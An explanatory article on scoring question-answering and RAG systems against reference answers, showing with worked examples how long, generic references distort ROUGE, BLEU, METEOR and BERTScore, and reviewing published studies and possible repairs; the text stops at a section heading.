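# Evaluating question answering over a document collection when the reference answers are long and generic

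## What does it mean to score an answer against a reference answer?

Question answering over a document collection means answering questions in ordinary language from a particular body of text, such as a company's manuals, a hospital's guidelines or a laboratory's internal notes. Many systems do this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages in the collection and gives them to a large language model (LLM), which writes the answer. To evaluate such a system, developers assemble a test set of questions and write a reference answer to each in advance, also known as the ground truth or gold answer. They then score how closely the system's answer, called the candidate answer, matches the reference answer. A fault in either answer can change the score.

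### The system and its test set

A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date and doesn't include a client's files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as the default way to deal with these limits. A RAG system supplies outside text when a question arrives, without changing the model.

*chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example, an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Its collection holds more than 30,000 documents from wikis, software guides, forum threads and papers. The software cuts each document into sections of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each section into four smaller chunks. An encoder, a separate and smaller model, turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers.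 Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a physicist types a question, the encoder converts it too, and the database returns the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. A keyword search runs alongside, and the system merges the two rankings. It then gives the language model the question and the sections that contain the highest-ranked chunks.

Specialist collections seldom come with a test set. Lovin (2025), in *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant*, found no public test set for the international standards on sustainability reporting, and used language models to generate 1,063 question-answer pairs from the standards. Egan and colleagues did much the same for two of their sources. They gave an LLM a passage and told it to write a realistic question from a particular perspective, such as an early-career student's, and then a reference answer based on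 that passage alone. For the forum, they used real questions and the community's accepted answers.

### One number for several qualities

*YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) grades answers to scientific questions from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: cohesion, conciseness, readability, coherence, integration of sources, relevancy, correctness, completeness and informativeness. For an assistant that works from specialist documents, the most important qualities are probably correctness, completeness, relevance and support from the documents. An answer can easily have some of these and lack others. For example, it can be true but irrelevant, or correct in every sentence but incomplete because it omits an important exception.

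A similarity score combines correctness, completeness, relevance and support into one number. This is defensible only if the reference itself has all four qualities and contains nothing the question did not call for. Similarity to the reference is then evidence that an answer has them too. If the reference falls short, the score can still be computed, but readers cannot tell from the score alone that the reference is flawed.

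Researchers usually don't say which quality a score is meant to measure. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 50 randomly chosen papers on text generation by hand and found that only 21 to 36% of the mentions of a metric stated what it was supposed to measure. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) recommends that developers test the available metrics against the criterion they care about before relying on any of them, because that criterion varies from project to project.

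### Overlap metrics: ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR

The older metrics count shared words. Suppose that someone asks a maintenance assistant how often to change a filter.

- Reference: "Operators must replace the filter every six months." (8 words)
- Candidate: "The filter needs replacing every six months." (7 words)

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the two sentences share five words: *the*, *filter*, *every*, *six* and *months*. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate, here 5/8 or 0.625. Precision (P) is the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference, here 5/7 or 0.714. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.667.

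ROUGE is a family of scores that researchers devised for automatic summaries, where the main worry is whether the summary covers the content of a model summary. It therefore began as a measure of recall. ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

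ROUGE-1 in the example is the recall already computed, 0.625. For ROUGE-2 the reference has seven word pairs, and three of them recur in the candidate (*the filter*, *every six*, *six months*), which gives 3/7 or 0.429. ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\text{length of LCS}}{\text{length of reference}}$$

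The series here is *the filter every six months*, so ROUGE-L is again 5/8. Many evaluations now report the F1 versions of these scores under the same names. Which version is used matters when the candidate and reference differ greatly in length.

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, runs the other way and measures precision. For each *n* from 1 to *N*, usually 4, it takes the share $p_n$ of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference, counting a repeated n-gram no more often than the reference contains it. It then combines the shares by a geometric mean:

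$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\right)$$

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a candidate of two safe words could score perfectly. The brevity penalty *BP* corrects for this. With a candidate of *c* words and a reference of *r* words, *BP* is 1 if *c* is greater than *r* and $\exp(1 - r/c)$ otherwise. In the example, *BP* is exp(1 − 8/7), or 0.867, and the precisions are 5/7, 3/6, 1/5 and 0/4. Because the last precision is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, and a correct answer gets a BLEU of 0. If the count stops at three-word runs, BLEU is 0.867 × 0.415, or about 0.36.

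Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, made this complaint among others. BLEU's designers meant it for totals over a whole test set, and on single sentences it can be meaningless. METEOR, their alternative, pairs off individual words, first those that are identical, then those with the same stem, then synonyms. From the pairs it computes precision *P* and recall *R* and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

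$$F_{mean} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}$$

A penalty then lowers the score for scrambled order. It depends on the number of chunks, which are unbroken runs of paired words standing in the same order in both texts:

$$\text{METEOR} = F_{mean}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{paired words}}\right)^3\right)$$

Stemming pairs *replacing* with *replace*, so the example now has six pairs, with P = 6/7, R = 6/8 and $F_{mean}$ = 0.759. The pairs fall into three chunks (*the filter*, *replacing*, *every six months*), so the penalty is 0.5 × (3/6)³, or 0.0625, and the final score is 0.712. Some evidence supports the heavy weight on recall. On Chinese-to-English translation, Banerjee and Lavie found that plain word recall had a correlation of 0.941 with human ratings of whole systems, compared with 0.817 for BLEU, though they compared only seven systems.

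None of these calculations tests whether the answer is right. The correct reply "Change the filter twice a year" to the same question shares two words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.286, while the wrong reply "The filter needs replacing every nine months" gets 0.533.

### Embedding metrics: BERTScore and cosine similarity

Embedding metrics aim to give credit for meaning where the words differ. They rest on the measure that retrieval systems use to find passages. For two lists of numbers **a** and **b**, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

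$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products; the bottom line divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Values run from −1 to 1. If an encoder with only two dimensions placed the candidate at (3, 4) and the reference at (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. In the simplest use of this metric, an evaluator embeds the whole candidate and the whole reference and reports their similarity. Egan and colleagues cut their documents into chunks for retrieval because a long document that spans several topics loses information when it is compressed into a single list. A long reference answer can lose information in the same way, but evaluators do not normally cut it up.

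BERTScore compares the texts token by token. A language model gives each token its own embedding, which depends on the words around it, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between token *i* of the candidate and token *j* of the reference. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), a study of air quality in the Los Angeles wildfires, gives the formulas for a candidate of *m* tokens and a reference of *n*:

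$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j s_{ij} \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i s_{ij} \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision matches each candidate token with its nearest neighbour in the reference and averages the similarities, and recall does the same for each reference token against the candidate. Real similarities come from the model; the ones here are invented to show the arithmetic. Identical words score 0.95, *replacing* and *replace* 0.90, and *needs* and *must* 0.70. The reference word *operators* has no counterpart in the candidate and scores 0.50 with its nearest neighbour. Precision is then (5 × 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.70)/7, or 0.907. Recall is (5 × 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.50)/8, or 0.856, and F1 is 0.881. Every token has a nearest neighbour, so even a word with no real counterpart adds to the total.

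A BERTScore also depends on the model used to compute it. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the metric, recommends the 24-layer model RoBERTa-large for English but reports that no configuration clearly beats all others. Some implementations rescale the scores so that unrelated sentences get values near zero. Answers of similar quality may therefore get a BERTScore of 0.88 in one paper and 0.23 in another.

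### What the metrics assume about the reference

BLEU and METEOR were developed for translation, where comparing an answer with a reference works relatively well. The source sentence determines what the translation has to express, so two good translations differ mainly in wording. Test sets can sample this variation by including several references. In the data that Banerjee and Lavie used, every sentence had four reference translations, and METEOR scored the candidate against each and kept the best score. BLEU pools the references, and its designers left out recall because it is unclear what recall would mean against several texts at once.

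A question about a document collection leaves much of the answer's content open. Asked how often a filter needs maintenance, one expert might answer in five words, while another explains what the filter does, gives the interval, adds the exception for dusty sites and names the form to fill in. If each question has only one reference answer, that writer's choice of content and vocabulary becomes part of the standard.

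Yang and colleagues think overlap metrics persist partly because answers are scored against a single reference, and counting the words shared with one fixed text is fast and always gives the same result. They advise researchers to prefer metrics such as BERTScore where a reference exists. That advice addresses differences in wording, but it doesn't help decide which statements belonged in the reference.

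### Long and generic references

A statement in an answer is specific if it answers that question and few others, and generic if it would fit many other questions over the same documents. Specific statements typically contain a date, a condition, a name or a number. A simple test is to move the statement under a different question from the same test set and see whether it still reads as a sensible part of the answer. Specificity is a matter of degree and depends on the collection. For example, advice to consult a doctor tells a reader something in a collection of car manuals but almost nothing in a collection of drug leaflets.

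The reference answer to the filter question might well have been: "Regular maintenance is essential to safe operation. Operators must replace the filter every six months. Staff should follow the manufacturer's instructions and contact a qualified technician if in doubt." Eight of its 29 words answer the question, and the other 21 could appear in the answer to almost any question about the machine. Length and genericness are separate properties, since a reference can list twelve dose limits and be wholly specific, or say only "It depends on the circumstances" and fit any question. They tend to occur together because adding generic statements is the easiest way to lengthen an answer, and the combination distorts scores.

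Instructions to annotators are one source of long, generic reference answers. An annotator told to write a comprehensive answer has good reason to include background and caveats, and no reason to leave out a true sentence. Wanting coverage is natural. D'Souza and colleagues, for example, define completeness by whether an answer is "a comprehensive encapsulation of the relevant information" in the source abstracts. If the passages are full of background, a writer following a similar standard will fill the reference with it too.

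Other references were originally written for a different purpose. Someone building a test set finds the paragraph of the manual that contains the answer and copies all of it, including the scope note above and the warning below. Expert commentary on a regulation has the same problem, because the commentator explains a provision in general, without knowing what readers will ask, and the test set later pairs that explanation with one narrow question.

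Language models now write many reference answers or condense them from longer documents, and they readily add an opening that restates the topic and a closing recommendation. Quality checks may not catch these additions. Egan and colleagues automatically checked their generated question-answer pairs for relevance, correctness and whether the source passage could answer the question, and they inspected samples by hand. A true sentence of general background from the right passage could pass all three automatic checks. Lovin's pipeline graded its pairs on several dimensions, including faithfulness, relevance and domain specificity, and the pairs averaged 8.16 out of 10. But a sentence specific to sustainability reporting can still fit hundreds of questions about it.

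Templates also make references generic. If every reference in a test set has to give a definition, the rule, its exceptions and a contact point, much of each reference repeats what is in the others. When a language model writes the references, including a few sample answers in the prompt can have the same effect, even if nobody planned a template.

### Where these metrics are in use now

Published work still uses overlap and embedding metrics, even though an LLM can now grade answers directly. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 95% used automatic metrics. Grading by LLM rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but BLEU and ROUGE mostly remained in use alongside it. Question-answering papers were also about half as likely as others to include any human evaluation. Much of that work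 concerns short answers that a program can compare with the reference character by character, so the figures are only indirect evidence about long answers from specialist documents.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) covers 128 highly cited RAG studies. Accuracy was the most frequent metric, exact match and word-level F1 were very common, BLEU and ROUGE-L were common, and about a third of the studies reported some human judgement. The review included only papers with enough citations, which biases it towards older practices. The preference for overlap metrics is even clearer in medicine. Of 113 studies in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a review that covers more than question answering, 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU, 20 used BERTScore, and 36 asked people to rate the text on a scale.

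*Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* (2025) scores generated answers against references from a human evaluator with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The chATLAS benchmark includes exact match, F1, ROUGE and embedding similarity, and also uses an LLM to judge correctness when comparing answer-writing models.

Competitions also depend on these scores. In the 2026 LongEval-RAG task at CLEF, a European evaluation forum, teams received questions, each with ten scientific papers, some of them irrelevant, and had to submit answers with citations. The organisers compared these with gold answers that the teams could not see, using ROUGE and BERTScore as the main measures of answer quality. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) reports results for the team's own entries and the organisers' baseline. The team's corrective pipeline filters the passages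 before answering, removes unsupported citations afterwards, and declines to answer when the passages lack the information.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' naive baseline | 0.142 | 0.023 | 0.082 | −0.118 |
| Standard RAG pipeline | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Corrective pipeline | 0.201 | 0.024 | 0.126 | 0.076 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 0.284 | 0.057 | 0.169 | 0.157 |
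| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.292 | 0.062 | 0.188 | 0.227 |

The negative BERTScore probably reflects rescaling. ROUGE-2 does not distinguish the naive baseline from the standard pipeline, though the other three metrics do. Michaels and Johnson attribute the corrective pipeline's lower scores to its refusals, since a refusal shares few words with any gold answer, even when refusing was the honest response. Although GPT-5.5 scores highest on every metric, Claude Opus 4.7 covered more of the individual points that the organisers looked for (44% against 31%). Whether a ROUGE-L of 0.188 is good depends on the length and content of the gold answers, which the teams could not see.

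## How does a long, generic reference raise some scores and lower others?

ROUGE-1 F1 depends on only three counts: the candidate's length *c*, the reference's length *r*, and the number *m* of words that the two share. Precision is m/c and recall is m/r, so their harmonic mean simplifies:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{m}{c} \cdot \frac{m}{r}}{\frac{m}{c} + \frac{m}{r}} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Every shared word adds 2/(c + r) to the score, so a number that answers the question counts for no more than the word *the*. Some of the shared words come from the reference's generic statements (*g* of them) and the rest from its specific statements (*s* of them):

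$$F1 = \frac{2g}{c+r} + \frac{2s}{c+r}$$

Suppose the reference has 200 words, 160 in generic statements and 40 in specific ones. If the candidate also has 200 words, generic matches can add at most 2 × 160/400, or 0.80, to the score, and specific matches 0.20. A candidate could therefore score 0.80 without answering the question. In real text, the two contributions are harder to separate, because words such as *the* and *if* occur in both kinds of statement.

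A short candidate's length also limits its F1 score. A candidate of *c* words can match at most *c* words of the reference, so when the reference has *r* words and *c* is smaller than *r*, F1 cannot exceed 2c/(c + r). A 40-word candidate scored against a 200-word reference can reach at most 80/240, or 0.33.

### When extra words raise the score

An answer of *c* words that matches *m* words of an *r*-word reference has an F1 of 2m/(c + r). If a system adds *k* words to the answer, and a share *q* of them match reference words not yet matched, F1 becomes 2(m + qk)/(c + r + k). The score rises if *q* is greater than m/(c + r), which is half the current F1. An answer with an F1 of 0.25 therefore gains from any addition in which more than one word in eight is a new match. The same rule holds for ROUGE-L F1, with the length of the longest common subsequence in place of *m*.

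This rule probably explains why studies disagree about length. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) used ELI5, a set of questions and paragraph-length answers from a Reddit forum. Cutting its system's answers short lowered ROUGE-L from 24.4 to 17.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Repeating the shortened text barely raised the score, presumably because repeated words add few new matches. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025), ROUGE-L and BERTScore instead fell as answers grew longer, which the paper attributes to extraneous text lowering precision. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long documents, describes an extreme case in which Claude-100k got an F1 of only 9.84 out of 100 because its answers were the wrong length.

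An answer much shorter than its reference has many words left to match, so extra text usually raises its score. Once the answer has matched most of the words it could plausibly share with the reference, *q* drops below the threshold and further text lowers the score. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found a non-linear relation of this kind between length and ROUGE F1, even among summaries from the same system. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) used the first *n* words of a text as its headline and found that F1 peaked at about 18 words, where ROUGE-1 was 4.2 points above the usual eight-word version. A longer reference moves the peak towards longer answers, and a generic one makes the extra matching words easy to supply.

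### Four answers to one question

In this invented example, someone asks a maintenance assistant, "When does the coolant filter need replacing?" The reference answer has 200 words and opens with generic statements: "Regular maintenance is essential to safe and reliable operation. Staff should wear suitable protective equipment and follow all site procedures." It has 160 words of this kind. The other 40 answer the question:

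"Replace the coolant filter every six months, or every three months at dusty sites. Replace it at once if the pressure drop across it is above 2 bar. Record the change on form M12 and send it to the supervisor."

Four systems answer. B appears in full, the others in extract.

- Answer A, which has 200 words and no specific content: "Regular maintenance is essential to the safe running of any equipment. Staff should follow all site procedures and ask a qualified technician if in doubt."
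- Answer B, which is right and has 40 words: "Normally every six months, or quarterly at dusty sites. If the pressure drop across the coolant filter is above 2 bar, fit another immediately rather than waiting. Afterwards record the change on form M12 and forward it to the supervisor."
- Answer C, which is right, detailed and 200 words long: "Every six months, or every three months at dusty sites, because fine dust clogs the 25-micron mesh. Close valves V3 and V4 and let the coolant fall below 40 °C before you open the housing."
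- Answer D, which copies all 200 words of the reference but changes *above* to *below*: "Replace it at once if the pressure drop across it is below 2 bar."

An operator who followed D would throw away clean filters and leave a clogged one in place until its next scheduled change.

| Answer | Words | Generic matches | Specific matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
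| B | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | 200 | 50 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 200 | 160 | 39 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

F1 ranks the dangerous answer (A) first, the empty one (C) second and B last, although B and C have the same 30 specific matches. C beats B only because it has 50 more generic matches, most of them words like *the* and *of*. If B's writer added 160 words of boilerplate and 60% of them matched, B would have 126 matches in 200 words and an F1 of 0.63, slightly above A.

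Recall-only ROUGE, the original form, keeps the same order and penalizes B even more. Precision-only ROUGE correctly ranks B above A and C, but it still ranks A above C and D above all the others.

BLEU measures precision too, but its brevity penalty removes B's advantage. For 40 words against 200, the penalty is exp(1 − 200/40), or about 0.018. Even if BLEU counted only single words, B would score 0.75 × 0.018, or 0.014, compared with 0.60 for A. BLEU computes the penalty over the whole test set, so one short answer among long ones barely lowers the score, but a system that is always concise takes the full penalty. METEOR gives recall most of the weight, and B's $F_{mean}$ is only 0.16 if METEOR matches only identical words.

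### Separating the causes

Scoring the four answers against only the reference's 40 specific words lowers A's score to 0 and raises B's to 0.75. C scores only 0.25 and D 0.325, because both are five times as long as this shortened reference. Recall against the same 40 words is 0 for A, 0.75 for B and C, and 0.975 for D. The generic statements therefore account for A's high score and most of B's low one, but D's reversed condition barely lowers its score with or without them.

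Shared boilerplate raises A's score, and it can even help an answer to a different question. Krishna and colleagues gave each ELI5 question a randomly chosen answer from the training data, and these answers got about the same ROUGE-L as a published retrieval system. The researchers attributed this to the style that ELI5 answers share. Where the references follow a template, as they often do in specialist test sets, unrelated answers probably share even more.

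B scores low mainly because of length mismatch, which caps its score at 0.33, or 0.67 below a perfect score. The words that differ from the reference lower it by only another 0.08. People do not seem to apply a similar penalty. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which concerns replies in dialogue, cites earlier evidence that BLEU and METEOR give higher scores to replies close to the reference in length, and reports that human ratings are roughly independent of length. Ganesan (2018) notes in *ROUGE 2.0* that when the reference is verbose, a recall score as low as 0.30 may still cover the content that matters.

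Correct detail that the reference lacks lowers C's score. The valve numbers and the temperature limit come from the manual, and a technician would want them, but their words add to *c* without adding to *m*. If C dropped its 120 unmatched words, its F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.57, so a developer who tuned the system on this score would have a reason to delete the safety instructions. Irrelevant text lowers the score in the same way. In one of Ganesan's examples, a rambling phone review that mentions a gift to a girlfriend covers 69% of the reference's words but gets an F1 of 0.305, because only 20% of its own words match.

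Ten words of B match nothing because of paraphrasing. For example, *quarterly* means the same as *every three months* but shares no word with it. The score drops more on metrics that count matching word sequences, because one changed word breaks every sequence that contains it.

Scoring against a single reference can be unreliable even when length and wording are well controlled. Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, where the task is to write a question from a passage and a given answer. They asked new annotators to write a second reference question under the original datasets' instructions, then scored it against the first. On a sample from the HotpotQA dataset, the second reference got a ROUGE-L of 0.34, lower than the 0.40 for sentences that reused the first reference's words but weren't questions. Random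 questions got 0.10, so ROUGE-L did detect a change of subject. The annotators had less freedom than someone writing a 200-word explanation, because questions are short and they already knew the answer.

### What embedding metrics reduce and what they keep

BERTScore was designed to handle paraphrase, and it helps with that. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". *BERTScore* uses this example to argue for comparing embeddings, which place *foreign* near *imported*. In the filter example, B would get credit for using *forward* instead of *send*.

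Boilerplate and length mismatch still affect BERTScore. Its recall is an average over all the reference's tokens, so 160 generic words in a 200-word reference still carry 80% of the weight. Suppose the generic tokens have an average similarity of 0.90 to their closest matches in answer A, and the specific tokens have an average of 0.50. A's recall is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.82. If answer B averages 0.95 on the specific tokens but 0.55 on the generic ones, its recall is 0.63. These similarities are invented, but to score higher than A, B would need very close matches for boilerplate that it does not contain.

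Text can score well even when it has no relevant content. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a paper on decoding language from brain recordings, scored fixed outputs that ignored the brain signal completely. They still got substantial BERTScores, although almost every word was wrong by an exact count. The paper attributes these scores to fluent, common phrases that resemble part of almost any reference, and adds that embedding metrics penalise dropped content and reversed negations too lightly. Cosine similarity between whole answers probably has the same weakness, since one vector for 200 words mostly reflects their topic, which is maintenance for both A and the reference.

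*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took sentences from company filings, financial news and social media and changed only the numbers. BERTScore gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences that report revenue increases of 2% and 20%. It scores an increase of 4% as closer to 40% (0.976) than to 3.56% (0.964). This is partly because the encoder splits *3.56* into separate pieces, while *4* and *40* are single tokens that look alike, and BERTScore pairs each token with its nearest neighbour regardless of how much the numbers differ.

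BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers. When Huang and colleagues compared the smallest and largest change to the same sentence, it ranked them correctly in 92% of cases with random changes and 83% with rule-based ones, such as multiplying a figure by ten. When they compared changes across different sentences, it ranked the rule-based ones correctly only 48% of the time, which is about chance. A model with further training on financial text did no better. Huang and colleagues tested only two encoders, neither of them the larger one that the BERTScore paper recommends for English, so a stronger encoder may handle numbers better.

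Even an ideal encoder would not help much with D. Suppose it gave *above* and *below* a similarity of 0.50 and every other token a similarity of 1. The reversal would lower the average score by 0.0025 in a 200-token answer, compared with about 0.06 in an eight-word answer.

### Repairs to the metrics

Developers who cannot rewrite their references can still change how they compute the score. The table shows the usual fixes applied to the four answers, and the paragraphs below give the assumptions.

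| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.995 |
| F1 without stopwords | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Recall with rare-word weights | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| F1 with candidates cut to 40 words | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| F1 relative to random answers of equal length | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| Best F1 after adding a short reference | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.995 |

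#### Removing stopwords

Stopwords are very common words such as *the* and *of*. Deleting them should leave the content, and this can help with short texts. In Ganesan's example, it raises the score of a terse phone review that covers all the essentials from 0.571 to 0.727, and lowers the score of a rambling one from 0.305 to 0.286. Adding a synonym dictionary, so that *screen* matches *display*, raises the scores to 0.909 and 0.357.

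Deleting stopwords does not remove the generic statements, because *maintenance*, *equipment* and *procedures* are not stopwords. The table assumes that stopwords make up half of the reference's generic text and half of A and C, and that A's matches shrink in proportion. The scores of A and B then barely change. C's score drops sharply, because most of its generic matches were stopwords (the table assumes that ten of the 50 remain). D becomes a perfect match. The standard English stopword list in NLTK, a Python toolkit for text processing, includes *above*, *below*, *before*, *after* and *not*, so deleting stopwords also removes the evidence that D is wrong.

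Ganesan also proposes counting only chosen parts of speech, such as nouns and adjectives. That would have the same two problems here, because it would count *safe operation*, an adjective and a noun, and ignore *above*, which is neither.

#### Weighting rare words

This repair is the best suited to boilerplate. Inverse document frequency (idf) gives a word more weight the fewer texts contain it. BERTScore's optional version uses the test set's own references. With *M* references,

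$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}\right)$$

A word that appears in every reference gets a weight of zero, apart from a small correction for unknown words. Suppose that each generic word appears in 80 of 100 references and each word of the specific passage in only 2. Each generic word then gets a weight of 0.22, and each specific word gets 3.91. With these weights, A's recall falls from 0.60 to 0.14, and B's rises from 0.15 to 0.61. Real specific passages also contain common words, so the actual contrast between A and B would be smaller.

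*BERTScore* reports that idf weights helped slightly in some translation tests and not at all in others. They helped more with image captions, raising one correlation between recall and human judgement from 0.888 to 0.917. The translation results are a poor guide here because reference translations seldom repeat the same advice. Test sets with templated references have much more to gain from idf weights.

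The weights measure how rare a word is, which is only loosely related to whether it answers the question. A part number in an irrelevant sentence gets a high weight. Boilerplate may not get a lower weight if a language model has reworded it for each reference. Words such as *not* and *above* are common and get low weights, so in practice D would probably score even higher than in the table.

BERTScore's baseline rescaling is a similar but much weaker correction. It subtracts a baseline *b* from each score and divides the result by 1 − *b*. The baseline is the average score of a million random pairs of sentences from the web, which have far less in common than two answers from one set of manuals. The rescaling is also linear, so it doesn't change the ranking of systems.

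#### Controlling length

The crudest control is to cut every candidate to the length of the shortest. If the matches in A and C are spread evenly, cutting each to 40 words puts B ahead of both, but C loses 160 words of useful detail. The ceiling of 0.33 remains because the reference still has 200 words. D reaches that ceiling because its first 40 words are identical to the reference's and the reversed word comes later. Cutting the reference to its first 40 words as well would make things worse for B, because the reference opens with boilerplate.

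Other researchers control length before the system answers. *L-Eval* tells the model how many words the reference has. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of how LLMs judge summaries, kept only articles whose reference summaries had 95 to 105 words and asked models for 100. Both methods make systems easier to compare. But with a generic reference, asking for 200 words encourages the padding that raised B's score to 0.63 in the example above, and A already has the right length. The filter in *Blind to the Human Touch* also left only 286 articles from one dataset and 276 from the other. A similar filter would leave too few examples in a small specialist test set.

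*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* recommends reporting average output length and comparing only systems in the same length bracket. This takes no extra work and prevents some false conclusions, but it doesn't show whether a concise system is better than a wordy one.

Sun and colleagues instead divide a system's ROUGE F1 by the score of a random system with the same average length. Suppose that random answers from the same maintenance collection score 0.50 at 200 words and 0.125 at 40 words. B then gets 2.00 and A only 1.20, so the method discounts boilerplate as well as length. C gets 0.80, worse than random, because it uses its words on details that the reference lacks. Length may deserve some credit, however. In a pilot study by Sun and colleagues, people rated short summaries better on verbosity but longer ones better overall.

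#### Adding references

Keeping the best score over several references, as METEOR does, means that adding a reference never lowers a candidate's score, so A still scores at least 0.60. How much B gains depends on what the new reference contains. With a second 200-word answer from the same template, B can still score at most 0.33. A short reference consisting of the 40 specific words raises B to 0.75, above A, but D still scores highest.

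Most ways of adding references vary the wording more than the content. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model produce varied versions of each reference question, which raised ROUGE-L's overall correlation with human ratings from 0.27 to 0.34 and BERTScore's from 0.38 to 0.44. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) tried one, five and ten references for news summaries. It found a moderate correlation with human ratings for summaries that copy sentences from the article, but described the general result as weak.

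Even many human references may not stop a non-answer from scoring well. ELI5 has about 12 per question, and the benchmark keeps the score for the best match. Those references were not independent, since Reddit users can read earlier answers and may try to add something different, but that should have widened the range of content they covered. Krishna and colleagues still found that copying the question five times scored higher than two published retrieval systems on the validation questions.

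*ASQA* (2022), a dataset of ambiguous questions that need long answers, has two annotators answer each question and keeps the higher of the candidate's two ROUGE-L scores. It also tests content separately, using a question-answering model that tries to extract from the candidate a short answer to each interpretation of the question. The overall score combines ROUGE-L with the share of short answers that are correct. For the filter question, the short answers might be "six months", "three months" and "above 2 bar". Answer A contains none of them, so its share would be zero however closely its boilerplate matches the reference.

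## How large is the distortion, and how can it be measured on a given test set?

The word counts in the filter example only illustrate the mechanism. To measure the distortion on real test sets, researchers have scored texts of known quality, such as an answer to the wrong question or a second human-written answer, and compared those scores with the scores of working systems.

### Non-answers and human answers on ELI5

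Krishna and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of this distortion in 2021. Their system led the public leaderboard for ELI5, and they tested how meaningful its score was. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the validation questions, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each text's score is its highest against any of the several human answers to the question.

| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, a retrieval system published in 2020 | 16.1 |
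| Human answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another published retrieval system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

The copied question scores higher than both published systems, and the random answer matches RAG, although neither answers the question. The longest human answer scores 3.2 points below the machine's, which is a large gap given that only 5.0 points separate a random answer from the longest human one. Yet when volunteers compared the longest human answer with the machine's side by side, 68% of the 203 ratings favoured the human answer and 14% the machine's. On factual correctness, 76% favoured the human answer and 2% the machine's, though there were only 86 ratings.

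The human score is probably a little too low, because the human answers weren't independent and the longest one had one fewer reference to match, since it couldn't be compared with itself. Neither point explains why volunteers preferred the human answer almost five to one. Most of the volunteers were computer science students who often didn't know the topic, so their ratings of correctness deserve less weight than their preferences.

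The same researchers also replaced the Wikipedia passages that their system retrieved with random ones. ROUGE-L barely changed, from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers only slightly preferred the answers based on the retrieved passages (40% to 33%). The small change in ROUGE-L was accurate here. The system was ignoring its passages, possibly because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data. A developer who looked only at the leaderboard would still have credited retrieval for the system's score.

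ELI5 answers are long, but nobody wrote them from a template, so the results are better evidence about the effects of length and shared style than about the effects of generic statements.

### The same questions with long and short references

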